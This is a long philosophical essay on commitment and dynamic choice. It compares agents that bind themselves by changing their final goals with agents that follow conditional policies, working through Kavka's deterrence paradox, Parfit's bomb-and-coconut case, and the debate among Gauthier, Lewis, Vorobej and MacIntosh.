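# Commitment by Changing One's Goals Compared with Commitment by Conditional Policy: Irreversibility and Misfire

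## What is the difference between committing by a new goal and committing by a policy?

To commit is to do something now that makes a later act more certain than one's later interests alone would make it. For example, a saver might put money into an account with a withdrawal penalty, or a government might sign a treaty. People need to commit because a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice looks right by itself. Philosophers discuss this problem under the name "dynamic choice" (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice*).

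An agent can commit without outside help in two ways. It can change its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, so that it will later want to do what it committed to. Or it can keep the final goals it had when it decided to commit (its original values) and adopt a conditional policy, a rule for what to do in given circumstances, which it follows for the sake of those values. The two may look identical while everything goes to plan, but they lead to different behavior when the reason for the commitment disappears or turns out never to have existed.

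### The deterrence dilemma

The standard case comes from the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nuclear superpower that can reliably protect itself from a rival only by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat will probably work, provided the superpower intends to carry it out. But if the rival struck anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to end the human race. The superpower recognises that these would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, simplified the case by giving the state a single motive, which is to minimise total harm to everyone.

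Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100. If the state does not really intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent and the expected harm is 50 units. If it does, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected harm, including retaliation, is 2 units (1 per cent of 200). More generally, forming the intention reduces expected harm whenever p₁(A + R) < p₀A, where A is the harm of an attack, R is the harm of retaliation, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of attack without and with the intention.

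Now suppose the attack comes. The first 100 units of harm are done, and retaliating would raise the total from 100 to 200. Deterrence has already failed, so its possible benefits no longer affect the choice. The state also has no reputation to protect, since nobody will survive to be influenced by it. A state that judges each act by its future effects will not retaliate. The rival can work this out in advance, so the threat does not deter.

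Kavka saw a deeper problem than the rival's disbelief. The state could pledge to retaliate, but on his account it would only be trying to form the intention. A rational intention to do something rests on reasons for doing it, and here the state has reasons only for having the intention. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepted the odd result that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it, since forming it today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts that may deserve different judgments. He disagreed with the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued that if forming the intention is rational, carrying it out is rational too.

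The state cannot escape the problem by bluffing, because the case makes it a transparent agent, one whose real dispositions others can see. Kavka's superpower fears leaks and espionage, and he adds that a defender may also lie poorly, have to decide as a group, or face a rival who knows it well. He concedes that bluffing is generally promising and that few real situations fit his description. Lewis went further and called the case bogus as a picture of American nuclear policy, but he agreed that bluffing does not resolve the paradox, which by definition concerns cases where bluffing fails.

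The argument probably does not need complete transparency, however. On the numbers above, a bluff, which never ends in retaliation, does better than a real intention only if it keeps the chance of attack below 2 per cent. So a real intention is worth having if the rival sees through bluffs fairly often.

### Threats, warnings and promises

The state's position is awkward because it is making a threat in the strict sense, which means saying it will do something that it would rather not do if the occasion arose. A warning instead announces what the speaker would have good reason to do anyway. If a counterstrike would destroy missiles that the rival had yet to fire, and so reduce the total harm, the state could give a warning, which would require it to convey information but not to bind itself. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* applies to international relations a classification of speech acts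 in which a threat both commits the speaker and directs the hearer to do something, and a warning belongs to another category.

Promises raise the same credibility problem as threats, but with a different pattern of gains and losses. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, compared the two using stories about two farmers. In the first, one farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and both would gain from harvesting together. The farmer with the earlier crops wants to assure his neighbour that he will return the help, but he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he would only lose by helping. In the second, the neighbour stops helping to maintain their shared lane, and the farmer threatens to let it go to ruin, though he needs it himself.

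The farmer has to keep an assurance when it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only when it has failed. Helping with the second harvest takes effort, yet it leaves him better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, whereas abandoning the lane leaves him worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained it by himself.

This also affects how each becomes believable. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that keeping four promises gives evidence about the fifth, but a threat that succeeds is never carried out, so four successful threats don't show whether someone would carry out another. A state whose deterrent has always worked has no record of retaliation and needs some other way to show what it would do.

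### Three remedies

Kavka noted that a defender can hand the sanction to a "retaliation-agent", and listed three kinds: people known to be eager to punish the offence, machines programmed to retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, suitably altered. The first two belong together here, because in both cases someone or something other than the defender makes the decision. The altered self is a separate remedy. Kavka's list leaves out a further remedy, which is to follow a policy while keeping one's original values.

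A state could build a device that launches on attack and that nobody can stop. MacIntosh explains that a state that cannot rationally intend to retaliate can still intend to build this device, because arranging for something to happen is a different act from doing it, and the case for arranging it depends on how likely the event is as well as how bad. The state need not want the device ever to launch. MacIntosh adds that the device could also be a reflex in a person's head that moves the body whatever the person wants at the time. The reflex would still count as a device because it works by bypassing the person's wishes.

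Under a change of final goals, the state comes to want retaliation for its own sake if it is attacked. It cannot change its goals simply by pledging. Kavka suggests that it would have to start some causal process, such as re-education, and hope to come out of it with different values, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. He regarded this as self-corruption, though possibly justified. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, defends the change as rational by the state's original values. Nothing needs to force the altered state to retaliate after an attack, because it then ranks retaliation above minimising harm.

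The remaining remedy lets the state keep both its choice and its values. It adopts the rule "if attacked, retaliate" because having that rule minimises expected harm, and it follows the rule after an attack even though it still believes that retaliating only adds harm. Gauthier's work on rational dispositions and plans develops one version of this idea.

Resolute choice, a term associated with the philosopher Edward McClennen, means carrying out a plan because it was the best one when one adopted it, even though another act now looks better. A resolute state retaliates because it resolved to, and because a state unable to keep such resolutions could not have deterred anyone.

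Updateless choice reaches a similar result without requiring the agent to commit at a particular moment. An updateless agent always acts on the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. After learning of the attack, an updateless state still follows the rule that would have minimised expected harm across all the situations it might have faced, including the far more probable ones in which its readiness to retaliate prevented an attack.

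### Conditional and unconditional commitments

The state's commitment is conditional. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, which bind an agent to an act whatever happens, from conditional ones, which depend on events or on what others do. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A player who commits unconditionally to cooperating invites the other to take advantage by defecting. But if that player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other will prefer to cooperate too.

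An agent can often make an unconditional commitment just by taking a step that is hard to reverse, as an invading army does when it burns its boats. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that conditional commitments are much harder for an agent to construct alone, probably because it has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They also distinguish "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which leave the options open but change the incentives, for instance by adding a penalty.

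Deterrence needs a conditional commitment. A state bound to launch whatever its rival did would cause the harm it feared and give the rival no reason to hold back. But both a final goal and a rule can require retaliation only if there has been an attack. Either can also contain a release clause, a condition under which the commitment no longer binds, such as "unless the launch was an accident". A conditional policy differs from a changed goal in that it leaves the agent's values the same.

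### Four ways for a commitment to go wrong

A lapse occurs when the reason for a commitment was real but has ended. Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier retells, is a pure example. A rich scholar pays you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend, at that moment, to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and by eight the money is in the bank whether or not you drink it.

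An agent can also be wrong from the start about its reason for adopting a new preference. MacIntosh imagines a state that comes to prefer retaliation in order to deter an enemy, is attacked, and then learns that the attack would have happened whatever it preferred.

An agent can also lose a sound gamble through bad luck, without having misjudged anything. In another of Gauthier's farming examples, exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer who gives the assurance and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, while not exchanging is certain to be worth 5. The assurance is worth 6.4 in expectation, so he gives it, but the exchange turns out to be worth 0. The state that cut the risk of attack to 1 per cent and was attacked anyway is in the same position.

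One commitment can also collide with another. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, two states might each bind themselves to open fire unless the other leaves a disputed border zone first. Dafoe and colleagues note that this risk is smaller when the parties move one after the other.

Any of these can end in a misfire, where circumstances trigger a commitment but carrying it out does not serve the agent's purpose in making it. A lapse need not end in a misfire, since the occasion to act may never arise. The different causes call for different responses. An agent that can foresee a lapse could give its commitment an end date, while one that has lost a sound gamble may have no reason to act differently next time.

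### Two senses of "irreversible"

A commitment may be irreversible because the agent cannot undo it or because the agent no longer wants to. These two reasons are easily confused, but the contrast between committing by a new goal and committing by a policy depends on the distinction.

The automatic device is irreversible only as long as the state has no way to switch it off. If the state were given an off switch in the minutes after an attack, it would press it at once, because its values never changed. MacIntosh stresses that an agent governed by such a mechanism would revoke it if it could.

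The state with the new goal would leave the switch alone. MacIntosh says explicitly that final goals are not necessarily hard-wired, so this state may be able to change back. But it would decide whether to do so using its current goals, which favour retaliation. It would not regret the original change either, because it would judge the change by its new values.

The state with a policy has a working switch, and its unchanged values, applied to the choice at hand, favour pressing it. Its commitment is not irreversible in either sense. Only its view about how a rational agent should choose could keep it from pressing the switch. MacIntosh, building on an objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej, thinks this view is not enough to sustain a threat, because once the attack has happened, the best policy from then on is not to retaliate, and a rival who can see into the state can see that too.

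## What happens to Parfit's threat-fulfiller and threat-ignorer when a threat fails?

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) moved the problem of the failed threat from nuclear strategy to a desert island with two people. He was testing the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the single aim that his own life go as well as possible for him. The two islanders start out "never self-denying", meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for them. They are also transparent, so neither can bluff.

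### The island

People like this cannot make believable threats, for the same reason as Kavka's superpower: everyone can see that they would back down. Such a person would therefore gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, whatever the consequences. He might use threats only to protect himself from attack, but he could also demand the largest share of whatever a group produces by threatening to withdraw his help, or enslave people by threatening to destroy them along with himself. He stays selfish in every other respect, so he makes a threat only when he expects to gain by making it.

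One of Parfit's islanders becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other islander to work for him by regularly threatening to explode it. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the other islander a life worth living, since otherwise the other would have nothing to lose by refusing.

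The captive can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. The bomber can see this change, so he knows that any new threat would fail and that he would then carry it out and die. He therefore has good reason to stop making threats. Parfit mentions that the bomber was foolish not to threaten beforehand to take no notice of such a change, and the captive escapes partly because the bomber did not think of this.

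The captive takes a small risk for a large gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a free life is worth 100 to him, a life of slavery 10 and immediate death 0. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the bomber will threaten him anyway, becoming a threat-ignorer has an expected value of 99. On these figures, the change is worth making unless the chance of a fatal threat is 90 per cent or more.

Then both men have bad luck. The bomber forgets for a moment that the captive has changed, and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut that the captive has just picked. The captive refuses, even though he knows that refusing will kill him, and the bomber blows them both up.

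This result requires both dispositions. An ordinary selfish captive would have handed over the coconut, and an ordinary selfish bomber would not have set off the bomb after being refused. The captive took a sound gamble and lost. The bomber's disposition had brought him a servant for a time, but it stopped being useful once the captive became a threat-ignorer, and he still had it when he forgot about the change and made his threat.

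### Rational irrationality

Parfit thinks the captive acts irrationally in refusing, since the captive knows that refusing will be disastrous for him and better for no one. But Parfit does not call the captive himself irrational, because he thinks it was rational for the captive to become a threat-ignorer. He calls such cases "rational irrationality", meaning that a person can have good reason to give himself a disposition that will sometimes make him act irrationally.

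In the story, the captive changes his beliefs as well as his behaviour. To help the argument he is attacking, Parfit grants that nobody could become a threat-ignorer without coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Under the Self-interest Theory, the captive should then acquire this belief. Some philosophers had argued similarly that if self-interest recommends believing that it is rational to keep costly promises, then it is rational to keep them. Their argument seems to need the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, the act is rational. Parfit offers the coconut case as a counterexample to this principle.

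He has another objection, which does not depend on the island. The belief that it is rational to keep costly promises contradicts the Self-interest Theory, so the belief is false if the theory is true. If the theory is false, its recommending the belief is no evidence that the belief is true, just as a false theory that recommended believing the Earth is flat would be no evidence about the Earth's shape.

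Parfit suggests that people might need hypnotists to give them a useful belief of this kind. The hypnotists would also have to make them forget the treatment, because it is hard to keep believing something while remembering that you adopted it only for its benefits. Forgetting would make the commitment harder to correct, because a captive who didn't remember why he began to ignore threats could not notice that the reason no longer applied.

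Parfit also describes a case that involves no deception or danger. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and this desire drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that happiness is all that makes her life go well, so by her own standards she acts irrationally when she overworks. But she thinks the bad periods are worth enduring, because if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy on the whole.

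### Gauthier's defence of the act

Gauthier took the opposite view in his 1984 essay on deterrence and his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He held that people should aim to benefit themselves through their dispositions rather than through each separate act. On his view, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the person, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. So if it was rational for a state to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational for the state to retaliate.

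His most direct argument is that Parfit's position is inconsistent. To call retaliation irrational is to say that one should not retaliate. But a policy of retaliating if attacked is a policy of doing that act in those circumstances, so nobody can consistently approve of the policy and reject the retaliation it requires.

Another argument is that if an agent's reasons come from its aim, it would be strange for reasoning well to make the agent worse at achieving that aim. Yet an agent that always picks the act with the best consequences from then on cannot give a sincere assurance, and so loses the benefits of cooperation. Parfit advises such an agent to make itself irrational in a carefully chosen way. Gauthier replies that we should not accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats itself if another account avoids this.

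Parfit would answer that a useful way of thinking can still be mistaken. Gauthier agrees about beliefs, because a belief can be useful and false. But he denies that acts have a comparable standard, separate from how they fit into good deliberation. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, including the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends.

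Gauthier illustrates the point with the toxin puzzle. Most people would agree to spend a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight, if this would convince the scholar and earn them a million dollars. Deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it would earn them the same million without the miserable night. He thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who could do this.

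On Gauthier's early view, an agent may abandon an intention if its circumstances turn out quite different from those it envisaged, or if it comes to think that it lacked good reason for the intention at the time. The failure of a threat is not an unforeseen change of this kind. A state that adopts a policy of retaliation has already considered the possibility of an attack, so on this view it must retaliate if attacked. By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn this defence of carrying out failed threats, although he still defended keeping assurances.

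### Three principles

When Parfit first put the coconut case to him, Gauthier accepted that the captive should refuse and die. "We are unmoved," he wrote. He later retreated, and in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, published in 2001, Parfit considers how far he would have to go. The paper compares three principles, each of which gives a condition under which it is rational to act on a disposition:

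- **A:** we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better.
- **B:** we have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better.
- **C:** we have reason to believe that having it now is making our lives go better.

Parfit tries these on the original story and on two variants. In the first variant, the disposition has already saved the captive's life, perhaps because without it he would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. In the second, the disposition has also saved his life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

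| | A: acquiring it was reasonable | B: acquiring it has paid overall | C: having it now pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coconut case | Rational to refuse and die | No support for refusing | No support for refusing |
| Disposition once saved his life | Rational to refuse and die | Rational to refuse and die | No support for refusing |
| Once saved his life, and rescuers have landed | Rational to refuse and die | Rational to refuse and die | No support for refusing |

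Principle A gives the same answer in every row because later events cannot change whether a past decision was reasonable. Gauthier adopted B to escape the plain case. Once the bomber makes his fatal threat, the captive can see that becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out badly, so under B he no longer has to stand by it.

B is flawed because it weighs past benefits against future harms. If a captive would have died a year ago without his disposition to ignore threats, the extra year means the disposition has benefited him on the whole, even if acting on it kills him today. B therefore makes it rational for him to act on it. But he has already had that year, whatever he does with the coconut. Parfit asks why the captive should remain a threat-ignorer, when this will kill him, merely because being one saved him before.

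Parfit adds the rescuers because death might not seem much of a loss to someone who would otherwise return to slavery. With rescue at hand, the captive would be giving up a free life. Gauthier would have to agree that the captive should now try to lose his disposition. Parfit argues that if it would be irrational to keep the disposition, its past benefits cannot make it rational to act on it.

Parfit supports this by saying that the captive would be better off if he lost his dispositions whenever they became disastrous. This seems doubtful in the plain case because the captive is transparent, and a bomber who could see that the captive would lose his resolve when facing death would keep threatening him. Parfit allows in a note that perhaps only an unqualified disposition would have worked. His claim is more plausible when the rescuers have landed, since a captive who would give in only at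 that point would still have been protected until then.

Principle C avoids all three results because it depends only on what the disposition does for the agent now. It stops supporting a commitment as soon as the commitment stops being useful, so it is the natural principle for a lapse, where the original reason was good but has ended.

### What C would cost Gauthier

Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when we would gain by breaking them. He argued that people exclude those they cannot trust from agreements that benefit everyone, so each of us does better by being trustworthy. This is enough under A. It is nearly always enough under B too, because most trustworthy people have gained from being trustworthy over their lives as a whole.

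Under C, being trustworthy has to benefit us when the promise falls due, and Parfit thinks Gauthier shows at most that it benefits us while we are negotiating. Sometimes these times coincide, as when a trader delivers one order while bargaining over the next. But the farmer who is about to retire to Florida has no more agreements to make with his neighbours. Once they have brought in his crops, he would do better to lose his trustworthiness, at least for long enough to break his word, and C would make it rational for him to do so.

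Gauthier could reply that nobody ever gets the chance to break a promise secretly, because other people see through us too well. Parfit points out that this reply would give up what was new in Gauthier's theory and return to the old claim that honesty is always the best policy.

Another reply is that a trustworthy person cannot bring himself to break a promise, and that we cannot criticise someone for failing to do what he cannot do. Parfit applies this to the island, supposing that the rescuers have landed and the captive finds he cannot hand over the coconut. The strength of the captive's disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make it rational for him to bring about his own death. Parfit says that we could have acted differently, in the sense that matters, if nothing but our own desires or dispositions stopped us.

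So Gauthier needs something like B to defend promises and something like C to avoid dying over a coconut. It isn't obvious that he can have both. Assurances and threats do differ, and he uses that difference in his 1994 test, but neither B nor C includes it.

### A madness that wears off

Parfit's other main example, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, involves a disposition that ends by itself. A robber breaks into a man's house, hears him calling the police and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless the safe is open within five minutes.

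If the father hands over the gold, the robber might kill the family to stop them from describing the getaway car. If he refuses, the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious. The father has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and soon tells the robber to please kill his children, because he loves them. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe. He is also less likely to note the car's number, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone and can only flee.

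The father might hurt his family while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and this risk is small compared with the one he has reduced. The drug wears off, so he doesn't have to decide, while he is mad, when to become sane again. The captive on the island had no such protection, and neither he nor the bomber knew in advance how long his disposition would be useful. Whether the change is worth making depends heavily on how long it lasts. Parfit notes that if the father had to choose one disposition for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and give the robber the gold.

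Gauthier agreed that taking the drug was rational, and said that the crazy acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit therefore changed the case. The robber sees the father take the drug and already knows what it does, so the father's behaviour makes no difference to him. Before the robber leaves, the father beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

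These acts do only harm, but on Gauthier's view they are rational as long as the harm does not outweigh the benefit of being in the state that produces them. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He says that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve its aims, whereas the father is trying to frustrate his own aims.

Parfit then uses the idea of a side effect to answer Gauthier's argument about consistency. He argues that the intention or disposition makes a policy succeed, and that the costly acts that follow are not necessary to its success. We can accept that these acts will happen, and even agree that we should arrange for them to happen, without thinking them rational, just as someone can choose a medicine knowing that it will make him sick without thinking that the sickness is good for him.

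The comparison works better for the father than for the farmer. The drug has taken away the father's power to reason about what to do, so his acts are more like symptoms than choices. The farmer can think clearly and must decide whether to help his neighbour. If he believes Parfit, concludes that helping would be irrational and stays at home, then he was never reliable, and a neighbour who could read his mind would not have helped him. For Parfit's advice to work, the farmer must either hold a false belief about what is rational or do what he believes to be irrational. Gauthier wanted to explain how someone who was thinking clearly and correctly could keep his word.

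### Two replies to Gauthier

Lewis replies to the argument about consistency that forming the intention and retaliating are different acts, so he can approve of the first and reject the second. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* he says he uses "irrational" just as Gauthier does, to mean that the state should not retaliate. He finds it sad that the act one should do might cause the act one should not do.

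Lewis also raises a difficulty for his own view. To form an intention, you have to give yourself something that will move you to act when the time comes, not just say "I shall" firmly, and this would be a desire. But if you then desire to retaliate, retaliating satisfies that desire, and so seems rational after all. Lewis replies that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire does not fit with your other desires and acting on it does not serve them as a whole.

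This reply may not cover every case, because it assumes that the new desire still fits poorly with the old ones. MacIntosh's alternative is to revise the agent's preferences themselves, and if the revision went far enough, retaliating might serve the agent's desires as a whole.

Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, raised a different objection. As MacIntosh reports the argument, Vorobej accepts for the sake of discussion that an act is rational if it expresses the best disposition to have, but argues that a disposition to retaliate is best only until the attack comes. So by Gauthier's own standard, a state that has been attacked should change its disposition and not retaliate.

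Gauthier holds that a rational agent can intend only what it would be rational to do. So if retaliating after an attack would be irrational, intending to retaliate was already irrational before the attack, and the state loses its deterrent. Lewis can still recommend forming the intention, because he judges the intention and the act separately. Vorobej keeps Gauthier's link between them and uses it to condemn both.

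Gauthier can say that the state took the possibility of an attack into account when it chose its policy, so considering it again afterwards would count it twice. MacIntosh thinks this is wrong because the state faces a different choice after an attack, one it has not already made. When the state chose its policy, retaliation and successful deterrence were both possible results. After an attack, deterrence is no longer possible, and the harm of retaliating is certain unless the state changes its mind.

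A defender of Gauthier might reply that it is best to be an agent who stands by its chosen dispositions. But that is true only before an attack, since afterwards it is best to be an agent who reconsiders. Adding a further disposition to keep the first does not help as long as the state may ask, at each level, what would be best from now on.

Gauthier could stop this only by insisting that only the time of adoption counts, which takes him back to principle A. A state that follows A can make a believable threat, but it must also accept the reasoning that justifies killing the captive over a coconut. If it reconsiders after an attack, it avoids pointless retaliation but loses its deterrent. Vorobej's argument shows how hard it is to avoid both results while keeping the link between intention and act. It does not show that reconsidering is the right choice, since someone who accepts A will say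 that the state should not reconsider at all.

### What Parfit leaves open

Parfit and Gauthier agree about what the captive should do at the start. Parfit says that both theories tell us to acquire the dispositions that will be best for us, if we can. He and Gauthier disagree about whether it is rational to act on such a disposition when the act itself is bad for us. Even if Parfit is right that the captive's refusal is irrational, becoming someone who would refuse was still a good bet, and a captive who really has become a threat-ignorer will still refuse and die.

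An agent therefore cannot learn from this verdict how to build its commitment. Parfit says it would be rational for the captive to drop his disposition when the rescuers land, but the captive may still be unable or unwilling to do so. Parfit's examples differ a good deal on this point. The father's drug wears off whatever he thinks. Kate could work less hard on any given day, but she has a strong desire not to and good reason to keep that desire. The captive still wants to live, but he refuses to give in because he has come to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. If someone persuaded him in time that this belief was false, he might hand over the coconut.

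## Why does a rewritten goal outlast the reason for it?

Unlike the captive's resolve, the kind of commitment MacIntosh proposes does not depend on a false belief that an argument could correct. He accepts the standard theory of rational choice, on which a rational agent does whatever best serves its preferences, and applies it to the preferences themselves. He thinks an agent should change its goals if having different ones would better achieve the goals it has now.

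### The case for wanting retaliation

In the deterrence dilemma, the state can deter its rival only if it would have good reason to retaliate, which requires that it would prefer to retaliate once attacked. MacIntosh concludes that the state should change its preferences before any attack, so that it still wants the least possible harm in general but would rank retaliation above limiting the harm after an attack.

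Both of the state's choices then fit the standard theory. It changes its ranking because this best serves the preferences it starts with, and if the attack comes, it retaliates because this best serves the preferences it has by then. Gauthier had to argue that an act can be rational even though it goes against the agent's preferences, but MacIntosh justifies the same acts without that claim. He also avoids Lewis's objection that a new desire to retaliate would fit badly with the agent's other desires, since the state reorders the whole set instead of adding one desire to it.

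MacIntosh, in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), turned this into a general test. It is rational to keep a set of preferences only if no other set would do more to bring about what the first set ranks highly. He imagines a man with many marbles who is tired of guarding them from someone who wants as many as possible. The owner offers this person five marbles if he comes to want exactly five, and none otherwise. The person gets more marbles by giving up his original desire than by keeping it.

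An agent usually does well to keep its goals, because it will then go on working towards them. MacIntosh therefore wants the change to be as small as the situation allows. The state should go from hating all harm to hating all harm except in retaliation for an attack, and should not come to love harm. This restriction matters because a state that wanted retaliation unconditionally would have a motive to provoke an attack. MacIntosh also exempts from retaliation any attackers whom no threat could have deterred.

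MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational agent would change its preferences as soon as it saw the advantage, much as people come to believe it is raining when they see the rain. He argues that in these unusual situations the usefulness of a preference is itself a reason to have it. This is his reply to the objection that an argument for the usefulness of wanting retaliation should only make the state want to want it. If he is wrong, or if an agent's psychology is too rigid, the agent can still change its preferences through some process of conditioning, and should do so if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

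### Why the failure of deterrence changes nothing

The new preference can persist when deterrence fails, even though the state adopted it only to deter. MacIntosh explains this by distinguishing the reason for having a preference from the preference itself. A preference is instrumental if the agent wants something only for what it will bring about, but an agent can have an instrumental reason to acquire a final preference.

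Someone who wants a car only to get to work will lose interest in it when the job ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions a different case, in which a person deciding to have a child may not particularly like children but may expect to value the child for its own sake later. Suppose this person mainly wanted company in old age. If they turn out to have plenty of friends, they will still love the child, because by then they value it for its own sake.

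MacIntosh says that philosophers had recognised only three kinds of reason for preferring something: it is objectively good, it has a feature one already values, or it would bring about something one already values. He adds a fourth, that *preferring* it might bring about something one already values. In the deterrence dilemma, preferring to retaliate reduces the expected harm, even though retaliating would only increase it.

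A state that has changed its goals to include retaliation will still want to retaliate after an attack, even if it no longer believes that doing so will deter anyone. Dropping that preference would be an improvement only by the state's old goals, which it has given up.

This is also why it does not regret changing. It may well wish that its rival had not attacked, since it still prefers peace to war, but given the attack, it is glad to be a state that will retaliate. Unlike the people Parfit's hypnotists treat, it can safely remember why it changed. Remembering the origin of a final preference does not show that preference to be mistaken, because a final preference is not a view about the facts.

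### Do the numbers support the change?

Kavka had worried that a state that hates harm must have reason not to want retaliation. MacIntosh answers with some figures. Retaliating would certainly cause 50 units of harm and refraining would cause none, so he values refraining at 50. Preferring to retaliate brings a 0.99 chance of saving 100 units, because there will be no attack and no retaliation, and a 0.01 chance of suffering 100, because there will be both:

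0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 99 − 1 = 98

The manuscript prints 97.9, apparently through a slip. Since 98 is more than 50, MacIntosh concludes that the state should come to want retaliation.

This comparison does not work as it stands, because the 50 units are what the state saves by holding back after an attack, whereas the 98 is an expected value calculated before any attack. MacIntosh defends comparing them by assuming that the state cannot both prefer retaliation and hold back. That assumption makes the options exclusive, but it does not put their values on the same scale. He also measures the 100 units "saved" against a war in which both sides strike. A state that did not prefer retaliation would not face that war, because it would not retaliate.

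It is better to compare the total harm the state can expect, before any attack, from each course. If retaliation accounts for 50 of the 100 units of harm in the worst case, the attack accounts for the other 50. In MacIntosh's version of the dilemma, the rival is sure to attack unless the state intends to retaliate.

| | Chance of attack | Total harm if there is an attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
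| State keeps its preferences | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| State comes to prefer retaliation | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The change saves an expected 49 units, half of MacIntosh's figure, but his conclusion still holds. The change would be worthwhile even if the chance of the rival attacking an unaltered state were much lower, as long as it was above 2 per cent.

MacIntosh accepts that retaliation would still not serve the state's original aim, but he denies that the state had any separate duty to avoid retaliating. It wanted to avoid retaliation only because it wanted to avoid harm, and changing its preferences was the best way to reduce the harm it could expect.

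### Slavery, bad faith and corruption

Some objections to MacIntosh's proposal treat a state that has changed its preferences as damaged. According to one, the state has become the slave of a rogue preference that now works against the aim it was adopted to serve. MacIntosh replies that the state took on the preference willingly, knowing what it might lead to, and that it retaliates willingly because by then it wants to. On this view, the state's current preferences are its real ones, with no truer set underneath.

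MacIntosh seems right that an agent in the altered state is not a slave, but that also makes the agent less likely to correct itself. People who have a craving they do not identify with can ask their friends to help them resist it, whereas an agent in the altered state does not want to resist its new goal.

The charge of bad faith is that the state must be deceiving itself, since it once hated the harm it is now ready to do. MacIntosh answers that the state still believes retaliation does harm, and that only its attitude to this harm changes. He agrees that changing a belief for practical reasons, such as money, is irrational, because beliefs should follow the evidence. But he thinks no similar standard applies to final preferences.

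Kavka doubted this. In a referee's report that MacIntosh quotes, he asked why we should care about getting what we prefer unless our preferences are somehow grounded in the things we prefer. If the only reason for each preference is that it serves an earlier one, we never reach anything worth caring about in itself. MacIntosh answers that having a final preference for something just is caring about it. People are born with some preferences and can reasonably hold them without justification, so the chain of reasons can end there. An agent needs a reason only when deciding whether to change its preferences.

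MacIntosh also considers the possibility that some things are objectively good or bad. The dilemma would then return, because wanting retaliation would be good, since it deters, but retaliating would be bad, since it does pointless harm. He suggests that in this special situation the value of the preference might carry over to the act, making retaliation no worse than holding back. This is probably his weakest reply, because someone who believes in objective value can still say that it is good to want retaliation and bad to retaliate, much as Lewis said about the intention and the act. On that view, MacIntosh has shown at most that a state can have good reason to acquire a mistaken preference.

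Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, explains Kavka's charge of corruption as the claim that no agent who is both rational and good could form the intention to retaliate. MacIntosh agrees that the state would be corrupt if it acquired a tendency to act against its own preferences, or a desire to retaliate that clashed with most of them. But he sees nothing wrong with a coherent new set of preferences that ranks retaliation best, as long as the state's beliefs still follow the evidence. The new ranking fails only by the standard of the old preferences, which he calls "self-invalidating" because the state can conform to them only by replacing them.

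The state's old preferences gave it a reason to replace them, because doing so would probably prevent an attack. They gave it no reason to welcome retaliation. Judged by those preferences, the risk of having to retaliate was worth taking, but retaliation would still be a bad result.

MacIntosh has a better answer to another of Kavka's ideas, that a good agent wants never to reduce its own virtue. An agent that cared most about this would not face the dilemma, because becoming a retaliator would not serve its preferences. But this answer limits his argument to agents that care more about results than about preserving their character.

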